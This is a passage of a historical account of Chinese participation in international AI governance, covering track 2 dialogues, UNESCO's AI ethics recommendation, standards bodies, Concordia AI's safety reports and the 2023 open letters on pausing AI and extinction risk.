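The dialogue and the scientists' warnings both involved "human control", but the phrase meant different things in each. The security experts worried that a government would let a machine make decisions about war, which people could prevent by keeping those decisions for themselves. Huang Tiejun and his co-authors, and later Yao, worried that a machine might become so capable that people could no longer take the decision back. An officer who approves every strike has control in the first sense, but he may still lack it in the second if he relies on a system that he cannot understand or switch off.

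Schneider explained the security concern when Hass asked her about AGI. She worried less about whether a system really had general intelligence than about whether leaders thought it did, because they might then trust it with strategic decisions. On this view, AI could cause a catastrophe without escaping human control.

Before 2023, the two concerns overlapped on the reliability of existing systems. Allen reported a shared concern that machine learning often fails in unexpected or poorly understood ways, and agreement that it needed more testing and more research on explaining its results. Gao Wen, Huang and their colleagues asked for much the same in their 2021 paper on AGI. But Fu and Allen did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and when Fu wrote of "catastrophic damages" she meant damage from AI weapons.

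People from the two groups did meet, most clearly at an online panel on 16 June 2020 that CISS and I-AIIG organised together as part of that year's World Peace Forum. According to Tsinghua CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020), the speakers included Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Three years later at Ditchley, Russell and Zhang were two of the four conveners, and Tegmark signed the statement.

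In 2020 they mostly discussed the pandemic. Xue called AI a tool whose role depends on human choice, and Zhang talked about privacy and what companies should tell their users. Russell had just published a book on how to keep control of machines more intelligent than people, but his three proposals were that people should always know whether they are talking to a machine, that machines should never decide to kill humans, and that countries should avoid an AI arms race. CISS's summary does not mention loss of control. Russell may have chosen proposals he thought a security forum would accept, or the summary may have left out his larger concern. He and Zhang had spoken at the same Tsinghua event long before the British government planned a summit.

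Xiao was another link, since she was also a vice dean at I-AIIG. But the scientists seem to have had little part in the talks with Brookings. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Huang are not among the 17 people listed on the Chinese team. The list dates from 2024 and is incomplete, so one of them could still have attended a session.

Some of the Chinese security experts were openly doubtful about AGI. In the 2025 discussion, Hass said his Chinese colleagues had been more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Lu did not believe current methods would lead there. Dong gave a philosophical explanation. She said Chinese thinkers see intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience, while Western thinkers believe in absolute knowledge and so find AGI easier to imagine. This does not fit the scientists very well, since Huang expected AGI around 2045 and Yao works at the same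 university as Dong. Dong also pointed out that Chinese start-ups need to make money quickly and have less capital for speculative research, which is a better explanation, at least for companies. Xiao added that Chinese experts debated the question fiercely among themselves.

The subjects began to merge only after the meetings of 2023. In their April 2024 report, the CISS team listed among the risks that AI might exceed "human cognitive limits" through rapid self-learning. In February 2025 Fu appeared in Paris with Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who had convened Ditchley with Yao, Zhang and Russell. Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* records that they disagreed about openly released models. Fu thought openness helped people find and fix flaws. Bengio agreed, but worried about criminals using the models. That same month the CISS and Brookings teams exchanged 20 AI risk terms in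 Munich and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). By 2026 Xiao was writing that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts covered loss of control, as well as AI's use in cyberattacks and biology.

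## Chinese experts in international AI ethics bodies before 2023

While Fu Ying's team discussed weapons with Americans in private, other Chinese specialists helped international organisations write public texts on AI. The most active was Zeng Yi, the CAS professor who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. He joined expert groups at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and at the World Health Organization (WHO). Chinese engineers and officials also worked on technical standards and the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies, and took part in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

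Organisations picked some of these people for their knowledge, and these experts could in principle write what they thought. Others were delegates, who had to follow their government's instructions. Zeng served at UNESCO first as an expert and then as a delegate.

### UNESCO's 24 experts

In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO invites governments to apply its recommendations, which they do not ratify, and to report on what they have done, generally every four years. In March 2020, UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 experts from all regions to write a first draft. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), UNESCO's working paper for the group, states that the experts were free to decide the content and structure, but that governments would agree on the final text.

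Because of the pandemic, the experts worked online for six weeks. Zeng was one of six members who coordinated the working groups, according to IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*. He was not one of the group's six officers, who included the chair, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem.

The working paper included a list of documents for the experts to consider, and few of them were Chinese. Under national policies, UNESCO listed five documents each for Japan and Singapore but only one for China, the 2017 development plan. It left out the Beijing AI Principles and the governance principles of MOST's expert committee, although both had appeared in 2019 and Zeng had worked on them. Two other items had a Chinese connection. The Beijing Consensus on AI and education came out of a 2019 UNESCO conference in Beijing, and the agency used it as a source for its suggestions on schools. The "Harmonious Artificial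 Intelligence Principles" from 2018 probably came from Zeng's group, since his institute's website hosted them.

The experts named the Harmonious AI Principles in the preamble to their first draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May. The draft also includes a value called "Living in harmony", under which AI should not threaten "the harmonious coexistence between humans and the natural environment". Zeng had talked about harmony between humans and ecology when MOST's committee launched its principles, so he may have influenced the draft.

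There is better evidence for an origin in Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people. British delegates were given this explanation in 2021 when they asked where the corresponding paragraph came from. The 2020 draft already contained the idea that everyone belongs to a greater whole, which fits Ubuntu well. By June 2021 the value had become "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The Harmonious AI Principles, the clearest Chinese contribution to the draft, had also been removed from the list of frameworks after thirteen months at most. The list now included the Toronto Declaration, on discrimination by machine learning.

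### What UNESCO wrote about advanced AI and human control

The experts did not raise catastrophic risk in their first draft, although their reading list included the Asilomar AI Principles, which have a clause on existential risks, and the charter in which OpenAI set out its aims for AGI. The draft has only a sentence on the distant future in its general description of AI, and that sentence concerns how people see themselves rather than loss of control over machines. The experts wrote that in the long term AI systems could challenge humans' special sense of experience and consciousness, which would raise concerns about autonomy, worth and dignity, "but this is not yet the case".

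The UNESCO Recommendation that governments adopted does not mention superintelligence. Zeng had helped put the word into the Beijing AI Principles a year before he joined the UNESCO group. He may have tried to include it again and failed, or he may have thought it didn't belong in a text for 193 countries.

UNESCO's texts contain a good deal about human control. In 2019 the agency's commission on the ethics of science proposed that AI respect human autonomy "by requiring human control at all times". The working paper repeats this, with a note that human control might sometimes be harmful. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the adopted text, states should make sure that people can always attribute ethical and legal liability for AI systems to humans, and as a rule should not cede life and death decisions to machines. The drafters were mainly concerned with who must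 answer for a decision, and did not discuss what to do about a system that its operators can no longer switch off.

The commission's phrase also helps to explain the clause on human control in the 2021 Ethical Norms of MOST's expert committee. Zeng, a member of that committee, had received almost the same demand in his UNESCO papers 17 months earlier. This does not prove that he brought it to the committee, because the idea was already common, which supports reading the clause as a standard principle. An international trade union federation had asked in 2017 that people keep control of machines "at all times", and a Harvard survey cited in the working paper found principles on human control in 69 percent of the documents it examined.

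### From the experts to the governments

The experts revised their text after a public consultation, and UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, went to the member states. Forty-eight of them sent comments. In April and June 2021, about 300 participants representing 102 member states and 49 observers negotiated online. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the April session covered so little of the text that the chair, a Kuwaiti diplomat, arranged 12 more days of consultations, in which delegates worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

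*Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, records that Zeng also contributed to the intergovernmental consultations "as a representative of China". Zeng directs the centre, so this is close to his own account. He had helped write the text as an independent expert in 2020, and in 2021 he helped his government negotiate over it. This gave China a delegate who knew the reasoning behind the text. The double role makes Zeng's independence harder to judge, though nothing suggests that he hid it.

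It is harder to find out what China wanted, because the rapporteur recorded reservations by Russia, Iran, Britain, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco but did not mention China. Russia and Iran, for example, wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights" and doubted that protection for whistle-blowers would mean anything under their laws. Japan did not want to permanently rule out legal personality for AI systems, which most of the others firmly opposed.

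China may still have objected to some passages. The rapporteur usually named a country because it had asked her to record its position, so the report shows only that China did not insist on having any objections recorded. The report does not name every state behind other proposals. "A few" states, of which only Iran is named, wanted language against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, which China often criticises at the UN. The majority rejected the proposal, but the delegates added "including through multilateralism" to the preamble as a compromise.

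UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a vote count, in November 2021. Computer Weekly lists China and Britain among the countries that adopted it and gives the date as 25 November. IAMCR's page gives 24 November, which is more likely because the conference ended that day (UNESCO, 2021).

China accepted some clauses of UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics that hardly fit its own practice. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) quotes one, which says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring and mass surveillance purposes", and notes that some member states are known to use AI for such surveillance. China is one of the best-known cases. It gave up little by agreeing, since the Recommendation is voluntary, and Russia had persuaded the others to write "on a voluntary basis" into the preamble. China's assent is therefore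 poor evidence of how it meant to use AI at home, but it shows that China was willing to agree to a global text on AI ethics when a UN agency organised the negotiations.

The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and attended the negotiations on the first global agreement on AI ethics only as an observer, so UNESCO could adopt it without the Chinese and American governments having to agree.

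### The WHO and the standards committee

By April 2020 the WHO had its own expert group on the ethics of AI in health. Zeng sat on it as an individual expert, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, and the WHO published the group's guidance in June 2021. The guidance's first principle, protecting autonomy, is that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. For instance, a doctor should be able to overrule a program that recommends the wrong treatment. The guidance does not deal with general systems that might escape control. It is a collective text, and there is no public evidence of which parts Zeng influenced.

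Yi Zeng's membership may have mattered more for the contacts it gave him. He worked in BAAI, MOST's committee, UNESCO and the WHO, as TU Wien DIGHUM's *Yi Zeng* confirms, so ideas could move between them without any official channel. The arrangement was fragile because foreign organisations had few other Chinese scientists to ask who knew both AI and ethics and were used to working in English.

China had a stronger position in technical standards. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. Countries join such committees through their national standards bodies, and China's is a government agency, so a Chinese engineer there spoke for a national delegation even if a company paid his salary. The Americans ran the committee's secretariat, while its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for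 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

Hosting the first meeting and having a Huawei employee as chair gave China visibility and early information but not control, because a chair is supposed to be neutral and each national body has one vote. The committee also dealt with narrower questions than UNESCO did. Its 2022 standard on terminology defines "controllability" as a property that lets a human or another outside agent intervene in how an AI system works. This definition turns the *kekong* of Xi Jinping's slogan into something an engineer can check. The standard also defines AGI, but mainly to distinguish it from systems built for particular tasks.

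Companies have a commercial reason to attend standards meetings, since a firm whose methods become the standard has fewer changes to make. That may be why Chinese participation was broader in standards bodies than in ethics bodies.

### The G20 principles and the weapons talks

China took part as a state in the G20 and the weapons talks from the start. In June 2019, G20 ministers meeting in Japan endorsed AI principles taken from those the OECD had adopted the month before. The two sets are so close that UNESCO's working paper puts an equals sign between them. Under the principles, those who develop and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" and preserve the "capacity for human determination". Systems should be robust, secure and safe in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions.

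China is not an OECD member, so other governments had largely settled the language it endorsed before it had a say. Its influence on the wording was probably very small. About a week after the endorsement, MOST's expert committee published its own principles, with similar passages on fairness, safety and accountability but without "democratic values". The G20 text contains nothing specific on AGI or on AI that people cannot control. Its general duty to keep systems safe could cover both, but only if a government chose to read it that way.

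At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, China's diplomats came closer to discussing loss of control than Zeng's colleagues at UNESCO had. In a position paper of April 2018, they listed five features of the weapons they considered unacceptable. Such a weapon would be lethal, act without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, and kill indiscriminately. The fifth feature was "evolution", meaning that the weapon could learn from its surroundings and extend its abilities beyond what humans expected.

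Huang Tiejun and his co-authors described something similar in 2021, a machine that makes the rules of its own evolution. The diplomats used the idea for a different purpose. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, almost no weapon that an army would want qualifies, since few commanders would buy one they could not stop. China could therefore support a ban on using such weapons and go on developing others. The definition did not become the basis of an agreement. In 2019 the countries in the talks, including China, adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they had not agreed on a treaty by 2023.

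### The groups China did not join

Six countries outside the OECD, including Brazil and Argentina, signed its AI principles in May 2019, but China did not. China also stayed outside the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union launched in June 2020 to support research and practical projects, with a secretariat at the OECD in Paris. Countries did not have to belong to the OECD to join the partnership, since India and Singapore were founding members and belonged only to the partnership. The founders presented it as a group of countries with shared democratic values, and American officials described it partly as a response to China. There is no public sign that China asked to join.

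Chinese companies were only briefly involved in the main industry body, the Partnership on AI, which American technology companies had founded in 2016 to work out good practice with researchers and charities. Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018, and the partnership's leaders said that a global conversation about AI needed China. Baidu had left by June 2020. Press reports gave the cost of membership and the company's finances as the reasons. Relations between China and the United States were also deteriorating quickly, which may have made membership less attractive, but there is no firm evidence that politics decided the matter.

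Baidu's departure had little effect on AI rules in China or the United States. But a Chinese company lost a regular place to discuss safety with Google, Microsoft and the other American developers, three years before governments invited companies to Bletchley.

### The UN habit

China prefers the UN partly on principle, because every state has a seat there and no group of rich countries decides who may attend. Its experience in these years also gave it practical reasons. At UNESCO, a Chinese expert helped write the first draft and a Chinese delegation could defend it, whereas the G20 took its text nearly finished from the OECD, to which China does not belong. Chinese officials who compared the two would naturally want the next negotiation to take place at the UN.

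The work also trained the people who took part. Zeng learned how wording gets through two rounds of expert review and then more than a hundred governments. He also met colleagues he would see again, including Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist from the UNESCO group who later sat with him on the UN's advisory body on AI, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. But only a few academics received this training, along with some diplomats and standards engineers who worked separately from them.

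This work did not give China a detailed position on catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI. The delegates argued about gender, privacy, data and sanctions, and "human control" usually meant that a person should be responsible for a decision. A few Chinese scientists worried about losing control of advanced systems, but these organisations' texts contained almost no official language on that risk.

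## Concordia AI before the Bletchley summit

The Chinese members of these international bodies worked for the state, a university or a company, but Brian Tse attended the Bletchley summit for Concordia AI (安远AI), the social enterprise he runs in Beijing. It connects Chinese and foreign work on AI safety. The first character of its Chinese name is also the first in *anquan* ("safety"), and the second means "far".

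### Tse's route into AI safety

Tse graduated from the University of Hong Kong, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast episode with him and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to *Brian Tse* (2023), his SCAI contributor biography on a Singapore government website.

Tse described his career in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview for an American podcast. He left out the bank and began with Tsinghua University and a venture in deep-learning hardware about ten years earlier. He said AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had made him curious about how to govern AI. He went to Britain and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that started at Oxford. There he studied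 how governments had handled earlier dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

He also became a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, the industry body that Baidu briefly joined. Around 2019 he consulted for OpenAI on the social effects of early language models and on how to release GPT-2, which the company published in stages that year because it feared misuse.

Tse also co-edited a book for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. In *Brian Tse*, the Bush China Foundation gives the book's title as *Global Perspective on AI Governance* (全球视野下的人工智能治理) and says that Stanford, Oxford, Tsinghua and Peking University have invited him to speak about global risks and foresight.

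Back in Beijing, Tse worked with BAAI. He said this included developing one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, almost certainly the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. He did not say which parts he worked on, and Zeng Yi led the drafting. Tse's time at GovAI in Oxford makes him a plausible source for the clause on superintelligence, but the idea need not have come from there, because Huang Tiejun had also taken up the subject by 2015.

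### Founding, legal form and money

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that he founded Concordia around the time of his work with BAAI, but he gave no year. The date of the BAAI principles suggests the first half of 2019. However, he also said that he consulted for OpenAI around 2019 and returned to Beijing afterwards, which suggests late 2019 or even 2020. He first called the organisation Concordia Consulting. It had become Concordia AI by the time it started its English newsletter in 2023, though some foreign readers still used the old name that October.

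*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) describes Concordia as the only certified social enterprise in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. A social enterprise is a business with a social purpose. China has no national law that makes this a separate legal form, so the certificate does not show whether Concordia is a company or a non-profit body. The Bush China Foundation calls Concordia a "startup".

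Concordia AI has said since its first newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, that it is not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose as a potential conflict of interest that Concordia has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They state that none of these payments were related to their report.

The disclosure is useful, but it does not name the clients, give any amounts or mention donors, so readers cannot check whether Concordia has worked for a company whose safety efforts it describes.

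### What bridging consists of

Tse said he had founded Concordia to bridge "these different worlds", meaning Britain, Silicon Valley and Beijing, where he had worked. Part of that work is explaining AI safety in Chinese. On 29 October 2023, three days before Bletchley, Concordia released a Chinese-language report on the risks, safety and governance of frontier models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the release took place at an event of the Boao Forum for Asia, a China-based conference for political and business leaders, where Tse moderated a session on AI-generated content.

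Concordia, which has no official standing, also brings researchers in China together. It organised what it calls the country's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Tse, Ng and their colleague Yawen Duan co-wrote a long survey of alignment research that appeared on 30 October 2023. The survey covers forward alignment, which includes training a system on human feedback, and backward alignment, which includes checking the trained system and governing its use. Their co-authors included Gao Wen, one of the state's most senior scientific advisers, who had lectured the Politburo on AI.

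Concordia built a website of translated Chinese writing on AI risk for readers abroad and led DigiChina's English translation of a draft Chinese AI law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had released the draft on 15 August 2023 as their own proposal, not a government bill. Under the draft, the state would keep a list of risky AI activities that need a permit. An applicant would need staff who understood human supervision and technical measures to keep the system controllable, and a person would have to be able to take over at any moment.

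Concordia warned in a footnote to its newsletter that people did not yet generally consider the academy a key influence on AI policy. Without the footnote, a foreign reader could easily have mistaken the scholars' worries for the government's plans.

Concordia also brings Chinese and foreign AI experts together. In June 2023 it co-hosted a day-long forum at BAAI's annual conference, where staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind spoke alongside Chinese scientists. Foreign companies could probably accept an invitation from Concordia more easily than one from a Chinese ministry. The contacts Kwan Yee Ng manages for Concordia include the United Nations, the AI summits and track 2 dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page on her. She previously worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States.

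### The October 2023 report

On 23 October 2023 Concordia published *State of AI Safety in China*, an English report of about 160 pages. Concordia thought foreigners knew little about Chinese work on AI safety, and it knew of no earlier attempt to survey the whole field. The report covers domestic regulation, international policy, technical research, expert opinion, companies' voluntary measures, and public opinion.

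Concordia AI found that China had powerful regulatory tools but was not using them against frontier risks. Officials could in future extend the CAC's algorithm registry and safety/security assessments to cover dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI saw similar promise in the new ethics review system, which MOST and nine other departments completed that October. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields had to set up a review committee of at least seven people. For some projects, including highly autonomous systems that might endanger safety or health, the authorities also had to arrange an outside expert review before development began.

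On international policy, the authors wrote that China wanted to discuss AI under the United Nations and that cooperation would depend on choosing the right venue. By their account, Bletchley was not an obvious place for China to cooperate. They also included the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced five days before publication.

Their survey of research listed 13 notable laboratories that had published on safety in the past year. Most work on getting models to follow human intentions used variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the kinds of answers that people preferred in comparisons. The survey described Chinese work on robustness as having international standing. Work on interpretability was also extensive, but much of it concerned image-recognition software. Some groups had begun to test language models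 for safety, but they did not focus on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon.

They found Chinese companies largely passive. Many had published ethical principles since 2018, but these were general and did not mention frontier models. In 2023 some companies described how they tested their new models, mostly for truthfulness and toxic content.

Concordia AI found that some Chinese experts were worried about advanced AI as early as 2016, that concern grew after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and that open debate began only in 2023. Several experts appealed to "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Communist Party phrase for preparing for the worst. Concordia AI compared it to the precautionary principle in European policy, which lets a government act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete.

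The authors were most cautious about public opinion, because the surveys were old, small and vaguely worded. The surveys weakly suggested that Chinese people expected more good than harm from AI. In one survey, both the public and AI scholars thought AGI might threaten human existence but still wanted people to develop it. The authors took this to mean that respondents thought the risk was controllable.

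### Where the evidence was thin

The claim about regulation depends heavily on the word "could". Almost any system of registration or testing could one day serve another purpose, so the claim is little evidence of what officials intended. The existing tests were far from covering frontier risks, as a draft standard of 11 October 2023 shows. Under the draft, from China's committee for information security standards, companies would have to check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent would have to pass. A model would also have to pass at least 90 percent of 1,000 test questions. The 31 risks listed ranged from content that violates "socialist core values" to discrimination and breaches of commercial rules. Concordia AI acknowledged that the draft did not focus on frontier safety, but added that officials could later apply the same methods to it.

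Jeffrey Ding, who had recommended the report, made a similar argument about the algorithm registry in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). He thought work on security could be a "building block" for dealing with more advanced AI. He also mentioned the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". This affects any survey of Chinese safety policy, because a generous translator can find more safety in the documents than their drafters intended.

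The list of laboratories soon changed. In their May 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse counted only groups with a senior researcher who had at least three papers on frontier safety in roughly the past year. They removed five of the original 13 groups for lack of relevant papers, merged two others into one and added four new ones, which left 11.

According to the same edition, Chinese authors produced an average of six papers a month on frontier AI safety from April to October 2023, or about 40 in all. The average rose to almost 15 a month over the next six months. These counts leave out research on smaller models, so they understate Chinese safety research as a whole. But they suggest that the field was small when Tse went to Bletchley, and that the description "at least thirteen notable labs" was somewhat flattering.

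Concordia found no major state investment in safety research, either through National Natural Science Foundation grants or through government plans. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who tried to make advanced models easier to interpret, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he could not get enough funding. He said that many researchers relied on self-motivation and that he was not sure the work would help his career.

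The report states in its summary that Chinese companies were largely passive about extreme risks and that the state was not using its regulatory tools against such risks. The report is therefore better evidence that a debate had begun in China than that the government or companies had acted on it.

### An interpreter with an interest

The report came out nine days before the summit, and Tse shared it with other attendees. The British government had already decided to invite China, so the report cannot have been the reason for the invitation. It was probably useful to foreign participants as a survey of Chinese views, since few others existed in English. Concordia later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Nobody has shown that it changed what any delegation said or signed.

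Concordia hoped to change opinions abroad. Ng told the Carnegie Council podcast that after ChatGPT some influential people had described AI as a zero-sum contest and claimed that China did not care about its risks. In the Time magazine article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse later called that claim flawed logic that served as an excuse for a reckless American race.

Tse's organisation, Concordia, also has a practical interest in this argument. If foreign governments and companies concluded that China was indifferent to AI risk, they would have less reason to ask Concordia for briefings or invite Tse to summits. Inside China, Concordia needs access to officials, scientists and companies, which it could lose by being harshly critical.

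Many listeners also cannot check what they hear. The host of The Cognitive Revolution told his audience that Tse's evidence gave a very different picture from what many in the West assumed, and admitted that he had never been to China.

China Media Project warned in 2025 that the search for common ground could hide how the party's political goals for AI constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This criticism applies more to Concordia's choice of subject than to its accuracy. In their 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse excluded autonomous weapons to keep to non-military risks, and they treated "content security" mainly as separate from frontier safety. Both limits are reasonable for a report on frontier AI, but a reader who knew China only from such a report would learn little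 about censorship or the army, the main reasons many foreign governments distrust Chinese assurances about AI.

Concordia answers that its involvement in China makes it uniquely placed to understand what happens there, and that its findings come from objective analysis. It publishes its database of papers and tells readers to judge their quality for themselves. The first claim is fair, since an outsider would struggle to collect the same material. The database helps more than the assurance of objectivity because critics can check which papers Concordia counted, although they cannot as easily check what it heard in private and chose to leave out.

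Its official connections have also grown. After the summit, Zhou, Ng and Tse reported that Concordia had become deputy chief expert of the safety committee in China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four government departments set up in 2017. In the 2025 interview, Tse said that Concordia took part in national standards committees and advised government bodies. He also advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to *Brian Tse*, his profile on GovAI's website. These connections are consistent with the statement that Concordia takes no government money, which covers only funding and formal affiliation.

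Concordia's work now extends well beyond translating and convening. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and it says it was one of ten academic and civil society organisations that the hosts invited to the 2024 Seoul summit. It has published a new edition of its China report every year, the latest on 14 July 2026. Five days later it launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at the Shanghai conference, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Speakers at its forum there on frontier and agentic AI included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen.

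Concordia has used the platform to publish unwelcome results. In May 2026 it reported that developers were getting better at preventing misuse of their models but had made no progress on loss of control. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold. An organisation that only wanted to reassure foreigners would be unlikely to have published either finding. But Concordia also helps companies and laboratories write their safety policies, and in 2025 it worked with the Shanghai AI Lab, which develops its own models, on a framework for managing severe risks. When Concordia evaluates a partner's model, it is partly judging the results of its own advice.

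## Statements, conferences and closed talks from March to October 2023

Concordia's report came out at the end of an unusually busy eight months. Before 2023, Chinese and Western specialists had written together about ethics and weapons, but few Chinese scientists had put their names to a text that treated advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Between March and October, several Chinese scientists signed open letters, spoke at a conference in Beijing with some of the best-known people in Western AI, and co-wrote a paper. Others met privately with Western companies in Geneva.

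### Who signed the March letter

The first open letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. They also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

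Zeng Yi signed, and explained why in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* on 12 May. He said that large models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks, and that the companies building them rarely explained how they would prevent it. He thought six months would not be enough but would be much better than no preparation. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and perhaps more urgent.

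Zeng did not think GPT-4 was intelligent. He called current AI an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent. The dangers he described were false information and people handing decisions to a machine that cannot bear responsibility for them. So his signature is poor evidence that he expected the next model to escape human control.

The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reports on other signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong, who had quite different reasons for signing. Cai, presumably the computer scientist Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, thought people had only a couple of years left before AI grew beyond their imagination. Zhang wanted big companies to coordinate their work on language models, but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked about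 homework, as his university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy.

Huang Tiejun of BAAI may also have signed, but this is unconfirmed. *Wen Hui Bao* names only Zeng as a Chinese signatory. An early copy of the list would not settle whether Huang signed, because it included false names, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges.

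Chinese state media treated the letter as a normal subject for debate. On 3 April, China Daily published a comment, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). The *Wen Hui Bao* article that accompanied Zeng's interview also quoted a calmer view from Liang Zheng, deputy head of Tsinghua's I-AIIG. He pointed out that engineers had put brakes on cars before selling them in large numbers and were still adding safety features, such as airbags, a century later. He acknowledged that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, but thought governments were reacting soon enough.

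Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also surveyed opinion on the letter. By 4 April, 566 people across China had answered its online questionnaire. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 33 percent supported a six-month pause, either on systems more powerful than GPT-4 or on all large models, while 31 percent opposed it and almost 30 percent thought it would have no effect. But 91 percent wanted a mandatory framework of ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to the public, as did 83 percent of those who opposed the pause.

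The centre does not explain how it found its respondents, most of whom already used large models, so the figures may not represent the Chinese public. The survey does show that someone in China could oppose the pause and still want strict rules. Many who objected to the pause thought it was impossible to enforce or that China needed both development and governance.

### The May statement on extinction

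The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence released at the end of May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories ranked human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers that deserve priority worldwide. The centre kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about other matters could sign it.

More than 370 experts and business leaders initially signed the statement. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names the Chinese signatories as Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The Center for AI Safety's later list also includes Brian Tse of Concordia, Cai Hengjin, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Qin Hongwei, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. A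 research scientist at ByteDance also signed, but the list does not show which country they work in.

Zhang Ya-Qin is ninth on that list, directly after Bill Gates. Andrew Yao probably did not sign, because his Turing Award would surely have put him near the top, and he does not appear there. Xue Lan and Huang are also missing from the names displayed first, but this is weaker evidence that they did not sign, because they are not as famous abroad.

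The statement commits its signatories to no policy, so a professor at a Chinese state university could sign it without asking his government to do anything. But unlike *anquan*, "extinction" can't be read as referring to censorship or to China's independence from foreign technology. Zeng's signature in May is therefore better evidence than his one in March that he took the most extreme risk seriously.

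Two of Zeng's Cambridge co-authors from 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, also signed the statement. It may have reached him partly through them, although by then newspapers around the world were covering such warnings.

Chinese company heads were mostly silent on the subject. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, was an exception. In a speech in Beijing on 26 May, he called for people to prevent the loss of control of advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to the problem by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted countries with advanced AI to cooperate on rules, but his reasons were partly competitive. He said a country had to come to the "cards table" before it could have a say.

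### BAAI's day on safety and alignment

On 10 June, BAAI and Concordia co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment at BAAI's annual conference. The speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI.

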